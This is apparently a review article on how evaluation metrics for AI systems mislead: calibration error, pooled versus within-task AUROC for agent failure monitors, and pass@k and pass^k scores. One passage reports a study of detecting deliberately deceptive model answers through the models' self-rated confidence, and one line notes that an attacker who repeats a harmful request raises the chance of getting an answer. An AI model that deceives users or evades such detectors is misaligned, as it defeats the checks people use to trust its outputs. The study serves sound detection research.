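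Software errors can have a similar result. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, withdrew an earlier finding that a deepfake detector's calibration differed between demographic groups. The program had sorted images into equally filled bins and split those with tied confidences between bins in file order. Because the file was ordered by label, some bins contained only fakes and others only real images. If half the images are fake, a detector that gives every image a 50% probability of being fake is calibrated, but this procedure gives it an ECE of 0.5. After the correction, every confidence interval for a difference between groups included zero. The test covered only 70 people, so modest differences could have gone undetected.

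Noise does not explain all the cancellation in the earlier cases. In the Laya test, the two smallest groups were within their chance limits, and the group with 3 to 5 options was barely above its limit. But the group with 12 options had an ECE of 0.225, six times its limit. For Zuse, noise may contribute to the average of 0.035, but noise alone would be unlikely to produce differences as large as −0.071 and +0.091 in sources with more than a few hundred questions.

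### Correcting for noise and recovering the direction

Squared errors are the easiest to correct because noise raises their expected value by exactly the variance of the noise, which a tester can estimate and subtract. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) found that this correction brought estimates closer to the truth, especially with small samples or many bins. The corrected value can be slightly negative, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes.

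Sadatsafavi and colleagues removed bias from absolute errors most successfully by shrinking all the measured gaps by a common factor. They chose the factor so that, if the shrunken gaps were the true ones, noise would raise their average to the observed level. In simulations of perfectly calibrated models, this correction cut the average measured error from 0.0245 to 0.0083. For miscalibrated models, it reduced the average bias by 72% but the typical distance from the truth by only 2%, because the correction adds noise. In the heart attack data, it lowered the estimate for 500 patients from 0.0130 to 0.0067, still above the corrected estimate of 0.0039 for 32,000 patients.

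*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) avoids folding by using separate data to choose the sign and to measure the gap between confidence and accuracy. It uses part of the data to guess whether the model is over- or underconfident at each confidence level. On the remaining data, it averages confidence minus outcome where the guess was overconfidence, and outcome minus confidence where the guess was underconfidence. On average, a correct guess recovers the gap and a wrong guess subtracts it. If there is no gap, the expected result is zero whatever the guess. The estimate is therefore either right or too low on average. On two-class tasks with known calibration errors, most methods that used the same data for both steps overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of the new method.

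The method also divides the total into overconfidence and underconfidence, which ECE does not distinguish. Errors in opposite directions still cancel when groups share a confidence level. For model A, whose confidence is always 0.8, both parts are zero in the pooled data. Calculating them separately in each group and weighting by group size gives 0.05 of underconfidence and 0.05 of overconfidence.

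With many groups, a tester needs to compare large and small ones. In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) sort each group's answers by confidence and keep a running total of outcome minus confidence. The group's error is the difference between the highest and lowest totals, divided by its number of answers, so there are no bins to choose. They then divide each error by the noise expected under perfect calibration and report the worst group. Without this adjustment, their results were mostly noise. The adjustment makes a group's weight roughly proportional to the square root of its size, so a group with 1% of the data has about a tenth of the weight of the whole dataset. An overconfidence of 0.2 in that group would count about as much as 0.02 overall, even if the people in the group rely on every answer.

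## Failure detectors that recognise hard tasks instead of failing runs

An AI agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps, can use a lot of computing power on a run that ends in failure. Developers build monitors that estimate, partway through a run, how likely it is to fail, so that software can stop it or ask a person for help. Badly calibrated estimates can still be useful, as long as failing runs get higher scores than successful ones. The usual measure of this ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.

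One way to calculate AUROC is to compare the monitor's scores for every pair of one failed run and one successful run. The monitor gets one point if it gave the failed run the higher score, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise. AUROC is the number of points divided by the number of pairs, so a perfect monitor scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

If a test covers many tasks, the tester can compute AUROC within each task and average the results, or pool all the runs and compute it once. Pooling adds pairs in which the failed run comes from one task and the successful run from another. A monitor can get these pairs right just by giving higher scores to harder tasks. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency has a similar property, since a river model can raise its pooled score by telling wet periods from dry ones.

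### Two tasks and 100 pairs

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two SWE-bench Verified tasks from Django, a web-programming framework. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor scores every run by its task's failure rate alone, 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one. Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs.

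| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 90 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.900. Within each task every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is exactly 0.500. In general,

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC,

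where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. Here w is 0.18, the within-task AUROC is 0.5 and the cross-task AUROC is 81/82, or about 0.988.

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, introduced the cross-group part as a test of fairness. They compared how often a risk score ranks a positive case from one group above a negative case from another with how often it does so when the groups are swapped. *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) writes the AUROC for two groups as a weighted sum of four terms, one for each kind of pair in the table.

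The within-task AUROC is itself an average over tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues weight each task by its number of pairs of one successful and one failed run. A task that the agent always solves or always fails has no such pairs, so it doesn't affect the average.

The share w shrinks as the number of tasks grows. With 500 tasks that have equal numbers of runs and equal failure rates, w is 1/500, or 0.2%. If the agent attempts each task once, w is zero, and the pooled AUROC contains no comparison between two runs of the same task.

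### Repeated runs of the same task

To separate the two parts, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used public collections in which agents attempted the same tasks several times. Their unit is one model on one task, so two runs of a unit differ only in how the attempt went. In the table, a mixed unit has at least one success and one failure.

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Mixed units | Pairs from the same unit |
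|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 | 22.0% | 0.025% |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1 | 27.6% | 0.0034% |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 | 21.9% | 0.0088% |
| Latent Programming Horizons, Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 | 1 | 40.6% | 0.068% |
| Latent Programming Horizons, Qwen3.6-35B | 5,000 | 500 | 1 | 34.8% | not reported |

In each of the first four rows, more than 99.93% of the pairs compare different units. If a monitor of the Laguna runs improved from 0.5 to 1 within units, with no change in the cross-unit pairs, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.0003. In practice, a monitor that could detect failing runs would also do better on cross-unit pairs. Pooled AUROC can therefore reflect the ability to detect failing runs, but it cannot distinguish that from the ability to recognise hard tasks.

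Earlier papers on failure prediction often report pooled AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. On the SWE-agent runs, a "difficulty oracle" that scores every run by its unit's failure rate had an AUROC of 0.945 when pooled and 0.500 within units. The paper's abstract gives 0.945 as the oracle's maximum, but its results section reports 0.974 on SWE-rebench.

The oracle has an advantage if its failure rate includes the outcome of the run being scored. In the Django example, leaving out that outcome lowers the pooled AUROC from 0.90 to 0.81. But *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) points out that leaving it out creates a problem within a task. On the hard Django task, each failed run would score 8/9, because eight of the other nine runs failed, while the one successful run would score 9/9. Every failure would rank below the success, giving a within-task AUROC of 0. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues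 therefore leave out the run's own outcome for the pooled score and use the unit's plain failure rate for the within-unit score.

Even without the run's own outcome, the oracle still relies on the outcomes of other attempts at the same task. A predictor given only the task text and the software project's name reached a pooled AUROC of only 0.598 on SWE-agent and 0.616 on SWE-rebench. On LiveClawBench, whose designers labelled each task with a difficulty tier and a domain, a predictor using only those labels reached 0.826. One using only the identity of the agent's model reached 0.568, so most of the cross-unit signal on that benchmark came from the tasks.

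The next table compares the oracle with a predictor that uses features from the first few turns of a SWE-agent run, including message lengths, error messages and repeated actions.

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-unit AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Failure rate of the unit, nothing from the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |

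Some runs ended before the later checkpoints, which could have distorted the trend. But among the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-unit AUROC still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

Other researchers' monitors did no better early in a run. Before the agent had done anything, EarlyEval, a published system for predicting failure, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench, but its within-unit AUROC was exactly 0.500. After one step, its within-unit AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.52. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also trained classifiers on the internal activations of the two models used in Latent Programming Horizons. The classifiers' within-unit AUROCs averaged 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. The Laguna data were enough to rule out a value above about 0.554, but not a weaker signal.

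Failures were harder to predict for stronger agents. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, within-unit AUROC fell as capability rose (rank correlation −0.66), from 0.83 for the weakest model to below 0.5 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways too, so capability may not be the cause.

### Choosing a task and stopping a run

Knowing which tasks are hard helps in deciding where to use computation. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token limit. At each step, a policy chose a task and drew one of that task's recorded runs at random, and the tokens used in that run counted towards the limit. The aim was to solve as many different tasks as possible.

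On the Qwen runs, with a budget of 2 million tokens, taking the tasks in turn solved 53 on average. A policy that started with Laguna's success rates as estimates and favoured tasks with a high estimated chance of success per token solved 162. A policy that knew Qwen's true success rates solved 173. Laguna's success rates were good starting estimates because the same tasks tended to be hard for both models, with a correlation of 0.86 between their success rates.

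Stopping runs early was much less effective than choosing tasks by difficulty. On 250 of the Laguna tasks, a policy that took tasks one after another and stopped those that a monitor flagged after five turns solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than the difficulty-based policy. Adding the monitor to the difficulty-based policy lowered the number solved by 0.6 to 4.2 tasks, which is within the range of chance. The accounting favoured early stopping, since it counted only the tokens a stopped run had already used.

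To find out how accurate a monitor would need to be, they simulated monitors with chosen levels of within-unit AUROC. Adding early stopping to the difficulty-based policy began to help at an AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they had tested reached only 0.50 to 0.55. If a simulated monitor made more of its mistakes on hard tasks, the required AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00. On SWE-rebench, even perfect prediction did not help at budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, but it did at 25 million. Under a tight budget, the policy probably picks tasks that the agent nearly always solves, so there are few failing runs to stop.

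A pooled AUROC of 0.9 can therefore be good evidence that a predictor will help choose tasks or send hard ones to a stronger model, but it is little evidence that the predictor will help decide whether to stop a run in progress. The exact thresholds depend on the budget and the benchmark. All the policies that took cost into account used each task's average cost, which a real system would not have in advance for new tasks.

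The results also do not rule out useful monitoring later in a run. FailFast–RestartSmart, a system whose developers report token savings of 14.6% to 20.4%, ignores alarms during the first 20 steps and trains partly on signs of progress in the software tests. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest that these choices help explain why its results differ from theirs.

### Reasoning, confidence and deception

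Bulut had earlier found the same issue in language models solving mathematics problems. Several papers had reported that a model's internal activations predict early on whether its answer will be right, with AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.95. Bulut scored each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions by whether the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. These scores reached a pooled AUROC of 0.873, although 92% of the problems had only one other attempt.

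Bulut then reconstructed one of the published results with a smaller model and 128 problems, each attempted 256 times. A classifier reading the activations after four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. Within problems, it scored 0.496 when weighted by failures and 0.515 when weighted by pairs, neither distinguishable from 0.5. A second classifier, trained after subtracting each problem's average activations, reached 0.556 after 32 tokens, so the activations contained some information about the individual attempt. This information came mainly from three problems on which the model rarely failed. In two of them, the failed attempts were much shorter than the successful ones.

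Pooling can also change which of two methods looks better. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) compares ways of estimating confidence in answers to questions about sounds and images. The benchmark has four parts, which differ in difficulty and format. AUROC here is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

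| Model answering | Confidence method | Pooled AUROC | Average over the four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Spread of repeated answers (Semantic Volume) | 0.637 | 0.602 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Match between reasoning and input | 0.612 | 0.610 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Model's own estimate (Self-Probing) | 0.698 | 0.656 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Score selected from five measures of the reasoning | 0.650 | 0.660 |

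For both models, the method with the highest pooled AUROC trails on the average of the per-part AUROCs. Ghinassi and colleagues explain that the leading methods give higher confidence on the easier parts, which raises pooled AUROC even if the methods are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones within a part. However, the averages differ by less than 0.01, so the methods are nearly tied once pairs of answers from different parts are excluded.

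The weights also change between the two columns. The plain average counts a part with 250 questions as much as one with 1,480, so removing cross-part pairs may not explain the whole shift. *When Does Exercise-Specific Joint Selection Help?* (2026), a study of software that judges whether people perform exercises correctly, shows how to check. It recomputes the pooled AUROC using only people with both correct and incorrect repetitions, and computes the within-person AUROC with two sets of weights. Averaging over parts of a benchmark also doesn't remove differences between questions, because each pair within a part still compares two questions.

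In deception research, the pooled units can be prompts. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma et al., 2026) asked models to rate how likely their own answers were to be true, and tested whether low ratings revealed deceptive answers. Three of its five prompts explicitly asked for a false answer, and the other two asked for nothing false. The highest AUROC, 0.99, came from GPT-OSS-20B on ThoughtCrime, a set of 100 ethical dilemmas, with all five prompts pooled.

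On those dilemmas, the model gave deceptive answers 98% to 100% of the time when asked for a falsehood and essentially never otherwise. A detector given only whether the prompt asked for a falsehood would therefore also have an AUROC of about 0.99. For another model, Qwen3-32B, such a detector would have an AUROC of about 0.86, while the model's ratings of its answers reached 0.95, so those ratings added information.

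Asad and colleagues acknowledge that a pooled AUROC "partly measures which prompt produced the response", so they report separate results for the two prompts that did not ask for a falsehood. They also asked the models to rate how firmly they could defend each answer. On DeceptionBench, a set of scenarios with conflicting incentives, using low ratings to detect Qwen's deception gave an AUROC of 0.732 under those two prompts and 0.793 under all five. Pooling can also understate a detector's performance. On a third benchmark, MASK, pooling all five prompts lowered the AUROC from 0.723 to 0.644.

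### When cross-task comparisons belong in the score

Some uses of a failure detector require comparing runs across tasks. A company may apply one detector to all its traffic and send every run that scores above a fixed threshold to a human reviewer. The reviewer can then see a successful run of one task and miss a failed run of another. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) argues that an average of within-task AUROCs suits rankings used only within a task, while pooled AUROC suits a single score that ranks cases across tasks.

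Suppose a monitor scores successful runs 0.1 and failed runs 0.2 on one task, and successful runs 0.8 and failed runs 0.9 on another. Its AUROC is 1 within each task. With equal numbers of successes and failures in both tasks, the pooled AUROC is 0.75, because failures on the first task score below successes on the second. A threshold of 0.5 would flag every run of the second task and none of the first. A perfect within-task AUROC therefore doesn't show that a single threshold will work across tasks.

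The pooled score is informative for such a user only if the mix of tasks in the test is similar to that in the real traffic. The mix of patients can likewise vary between hospitals and trials. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) computes an AUROC for each group of patients and then combines the results. Pooling the patients could have rewarded the model for separating groups with different response rates.

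Movahhedrad and colleagues examined how much the mix of tasks matters, using 11,019 answers from the language model Stable LM 2 12B on four question-answering tasks. They compared 35 methods of estimating uncertainty in pairs, 595 in all. For each pair, they chose a winner using about half of the answers and tested it on the rest. In 239 pairs, the chosen method won on all four tasks in the test half, but in 66 of these the other method had the higher pooled AUROC under some mix of tasks.

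Many of these reversals depended on how the researchers defined a correct answer. They had found 62 reversals in the half used to choose winners, and only 13 held up in the other half under all three definitions they tried. In one of the more stable cases, a method won by at least 0.013 on every task but lost by 0.061 under one mix. In a separate test, they examined four ways of scoring an image classifier's confidence on distorted photographs. They compared each pair of scores at three levels of distortion, making 18 comparisons. In 15 of these, the same score won in all four families of distortion and under every mix of the families.

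Replacing each score with its approximate rank among scores on the same task removed all 66 reversals. This adjustment puts the tasks on a common scale without changing the order within any task. But any threshold then flags about the same share of runs on every task. If runs fail far more often on one task than on another, a company with a single threshold would want more alarms on that task, and it wouldn't get them.

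## Coding and mathematics scores when a model may try k times

A developer who cannot tell which runs will fail can let the model try several times and keep an attempt that works. This is practical when software can check the results, for example by running a program against tests. The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for one task

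pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.3, pass@k is 0.83 for five attempts and 0.97 for ten. The same formula gives the chance that an attacker who can repeat a harmful request gets at least one answer.

For k above 1 the curve is concave in p, so by Jensen's inequality, putting the average success rate of a set of tasks into the formula gives too high a score unless the model is equally good at all of them. Suppose model A always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while model B solves each task 40% of the time.

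| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average single-attempt success rate | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Average the rates, then apply the formula with k = 10 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| Apply the formula to each task, then average | 0.500 | 0.994 |

Retries don't help model A, because it solves the same problems and fails the same problems on every attempt. Averaging first hides this and puts A ahead. Averaging first always ranks models in the same order as their single-attempt scores, because it applies an increasing function after all the averaging.

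The average-first figure is the chance of at least one success when each of the k attempts is at a different, randomly drawn task. Someone with a long list of open problems who would be happy with a solution to any one of them could reasonably prefer A.

### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

A tester never observes p, only the number of successes c in n attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave an estimator that later benchmarks have adopted:

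estimated pass@k for one task = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With one success in ten attempts, half of all sets of five include the success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 0.5. The estimator is right on average whenever n is at least k.

Chen and colleagues warn against putting the observed rate c/n into the original formula instead. Because the curve is concave, noise in c/n lowers the result on average. For a task with a true success rate of 0.1, pass@10 is 0.65, but this shortcut averages 0.49 with ten attempts and 0.64 with 200. This bias is opposite in direction to the average-first error and, unlike that error, shrinks with more attempts.

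Success rates can differ greatly between tasks. Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing Python, on 164 programming problems. They print three of the problems, on which Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Its pass@10 on these is almost 1, 0.84 and 0.05, for an average of 0.63, whereas a success rate of 0.36, the average of the three, on every problem would give 0.99. On the full set, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. A uniform success rate of 28.8% would have given a pass@100 of almost 100%. More random sampling works better for larger values of k, so the single-attempt rate may have differed between the two tests, but even a uniform rate of 5% would have given 99%.

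Users also get the full benefit of a high pass@k score only if they can pick out a successful attempt. A version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when Chen and colleagues used the tests to select an attempt, but only 44.5% when they selected the one with the highest average log-probability under the model. A user without good tests would therefore get little of the improvement that pass@100 measures.

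### When every attempt has to succeed

A company whose AI agent deals with customers cannot discard the agent's failed attempts. For such uses, *τ-bench* (2024), a test of agents that handle retail and airline requests, introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. For a single task with success rate p, this probability is p^k. Because p^k is convex in p, averaging the success rates across tasks before raising the result to the power k gives a score that is too low when the rates differ.

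Two agents can have the same average success rate but differ on both measures. For example, one agent might always solve the same 80% of tasks, while the other solves every task 80% of the time.

| | Always solves 80% of tasks | Solves every task 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@8 | 0.80 | nearly 1 |
| pass^8 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

The inconsistent agent is the better choice for someone who can check the results and try again, while the consistent agent suits a company that can find out which tasks the agent fails and give those to people. For a company whose customers all want different things, the relevant figure is the average-first one, which gives both agents a 0.8^8, or 17%, chance of completing eight randomly chosen requests without a failure.

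*CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether agents can reproduce the computations in published research. On its hardest level, an agent based on GPT-4o had a pass^1 of 22.2% and a pass^3 of 8.9%. Its pass^3 would have been 1.1% if it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, and 22.2% if it had either always succeeded or always failed at each task.

Simple estimates of pass^k are biased in the opposite direction from simple estimates of pass@k. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 attempts at each, gives the simple formula (c/n)^k for c successes in n attempts, and also mentions the unbiased estimator from *τ-bench*, C(c, k)/C(n, k). With 10 successes in 20 attempts, the simple formula gives a pass^4 of 0.063 and the unbiased estimator gives 0.043. Because p^k is convex, noise in the measured success rate raises the simple estimate on average. For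 a task with a true success rate of 0.5, the simple estimate averages 0.082 over many 20-attempt tests, while the true pass^4 is 0.063.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used pass^k to test leading models on questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that need the same skill. Kelly and colleagues put every question to 18 models six times. Their strictest score, family pass^4, is the probability that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four attempts each, which takes 16 correct answers.

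The last column below raises the single-attempt score to the 16th power, as if every question were equally hard for the model.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 | pass@1 to the 16th power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
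| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt and averaged 86% on family pass^4. This drop is large but much smaller than the prediction in the last column, because each model's errors are concentrated in relatively few questions. The clearest case is GPT-6.2 Astra, whose pass@4 and pass^4 are only 0.4 points apart, so it gets nearly every question either always right or always wrong. GPT-6.2 Sol scores higher than Astra on pass@4 and lower on pass^4, which would suggest that it is less consistent, but both differences are within the margins of error.

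The errors cluster in particular questions rather than in whole families. If a model's failures on the four questions in a family were independent, its family pass^4 would be roughly its per-question pass^4 raised to the fourth power. For Gemini 4 Carbon, this baseline is 77.4%, close to the actual 80.5%. Among the top 12 models, the actual score exceeded the baseline by 1.9 to 7.8 points. A model that fails one question is therefore only slightly more likely to fail its variants, which suggests that most failures do not come from a missing skill.

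Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a panel of earlier models had got it wrong, so the 86% does not estimate reliability on everyday questions. Four people tried each original question, and all four were right on 86 of the 136 (63%). This differs from a human pass^4, which would require one person to answer each question four times. Refusals count as failures, and without them Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

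### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Differences between tasks are central to a dispute about how language models learn to reason. Developers often train a *base model* further by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RLVR models with their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RLVR models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters outscored its RLVR version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

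Two problems are enough to produce such a crossover. Suppose the base model solves one problem 30% of the time and the other 5% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate rises from 17.5% to 45%, but pass@100 falls from nearly 1 to 0.5 because the trained model never solves the second problem. The base model takes the lead at k = 5. If a tester averaged the success rates before computing pass@k, the trained model would lead at every k.

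Yue and colleagues found the same kind of change in the success rates on Minerva. Training a 7-billion-parameter model increased the number of problems with success rates near 100% and reduced the number with rates of 10% or 20%, but it also increased the number that the model never solved. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and does not teach it new ones.

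A model with hundreds of attempts may get the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model gave at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the crossovers in programming, because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

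Other researchers argue that RLVR does improve reasoning if the score counts only attempts with sound reasoning. Still others argue that longer training on more varied problems extends what a model can solve. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, points out that both sides of the debate had assumed the pass@k curves cross, and tests whether they do.

### Testing for a crossover

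For each problem, Yang subtracts the base model's estimated pass@k from the trained model's, then averages the differences over problems to get the trained model's lead at each k. To test for a crossover, Yang randomly reweights the problems many times, keeping each problem's weight the same at every k, and uses the variation to draw a 95% confidence band around the whole curve. Yang counts a crossover as confirmed if the band is entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger one. Separate error bars at each k cannot establish a crossover, because it is a claim about at least two values of k and the estimates at neighbouring values reuse the same attempts.

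Yang applied this test to nine publicly released RLVR models on 1,000 mathematics problems, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. One model narrowly passed, and none did after a correction for the number of tests. The nine included four models that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. All four fell behind their base models at values of k between 25 and 74, but for three of them the drop could have been due to chance.

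These results weaken the earlier evidence but don't refute it, because the test could easily have missed a real crossover. For one of the nine, ProRL-1.5B, Yang estimates that the test had a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the size observed, and that raising the chance to 80% would take 8,000 problems. Adding problems helps more than adding attempts, because extra attempts reduce the noise within each problem but not the variation between problems. In a simulation for another model, about a million attempts gave an 88% chance of detection when spread over 4,000 problems and 49% when spread over 1,000.

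The token limit could also determine the result. An answer cut off by the limit normally counts as wrong, and base models tend to write longer answers. Yang tested DeepScaleR-1.5B and its base model on the same 1,000 problems under three limits.

| Token limit | Base model's answers cut off | Trained model's answers cut off | Trained model's lead at k = 1 | Lead at the largest k tested | Crossover |
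|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | 0.5 points (k = 64) | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | −1.1 points (k = 256) | Visible, not confirmed |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | −1.5 points (k = 64) | Confirmed |

More than half of the trained model's lead under an 8,000-token limit disappeared when the base model had enough tokens to finish its answers. On programming problems, a 2,000-token limit instead biased the comparison against the trained models. It cut off 61% to 82% of their answers and 50% of the base model's, and they scored below the base model at every k up to 64.

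For a cleaner comparison, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems and removed any that appeared in DeepScaleR's training data. Yang then gave four trained models and their base models 128 attempts at each problem, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens.

| Trained model | Parameters | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Crossover confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | 7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes, first loss between k = 11 and 61 |
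| ProRL | 1.5 billion | 11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes, first loss between k = 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | 5.3 points | 0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

Crossovers therefore occur in some RLVR models but not all. Size may not explain the difference, since the four models also had different training. Even where the crossover is real, the trained model's lead at one attempt is far larger than its deficit at 128, so most users would still be better off with it.

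### The problems that training made unsolvable

Yang found that a problem's difficulty was not enough to predict whether RLVR would make a model better or worse at solving it. The base model solved two of the AIME problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each (11%). After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts (82%) and the other in none. Splitting the attempts into two halves gave the same result in each, so the difference was not noise.

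Training raised the mean success rate on these two problems from 11% to 41%, but pass@128 fell from nearly 1 to 0.5. To see how much such divergence contributed overall, Yang fitted a statistical model to the results and replaced each problem's success rate after training with the average for problems that had been equally hard for the base model. This amounts to averaging within each level of difficulty before applying the pass@k formula. The crossover vanished for ProRL and moved from 23 attempts to 51 for DeepScaleR.

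The loss came from a small group of problems that the base model solved at least once and the trained model never solved. For both 1.5-billion-parameter models, this group contained 33 of the 1,060 problems, or 3.1%. Each trained model solved only 11 or 12 problems that its base model never solved. In the other comparisons where the trained model fell behind, the group was usually around 2% of the problems. Removing the 33 problems turns each model's deficit at k = 128 into a lead of about 1 point, but this is to be expected, because it removes every problem that only the base model solved. In a more informative test, Yang removed the 33 hardest problems that the base model had solved, regardless of the trained model's results, and the crossovers remained.

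Some of the 33 may be due to bad luck. A model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing 128 times in a row. But in an earlier test, Yang gave ProRL 4,352 attempts at each of 22 such problems, and it never solved 13 of them. Over 99% of the attempts ended normally with an answer, and a single wrong answer accounted for more than half of them, compared with 32% on equally hard problems that the model could still solve. Yang then gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution to nine of these problems. It never reached the right answer when given 128 tokens, and did so 17% of the time when given 4,096.

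*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) suggests why rare solutions disappear. RLVR compares small groups of attempts at the same problem, and it can reinforce a correct solution only if one appears in the group. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight attempts will contain no correct solution. Training on other problems also keeps changing the model, which can make the rare solution even less likely.

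Zhou tested a remedy that keeps the model close to its base version on any problem the base model failed in all eight attempts. Across three training runs, this improved on ordinary RLVR in both single-attempt accuracy and the share of problems solved within many attempts. In Zhou's simplified theory, a problem's outcome depends on whether the base model's success rate is above or below a threshold. The two AIME problems contradict that part of the explanation, because they started at the same rate but had different outcomes.

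### Training that widened the set of solvable problems

In several experiments from 2026, trained models could solve more problems than their base models even at large k, the opposite of the crossover. Some of these experiments gave the model solutions it had not found itself. Yang trained one base model in several ways and measured pass@k up to k = 4,096 on 3,000 new problems. Four versions trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than it did at k = 4,096, although the test confirmed the crossover for only one of them. A version trained to imitate worked solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout and solved 24 more problems at k = 4,096.

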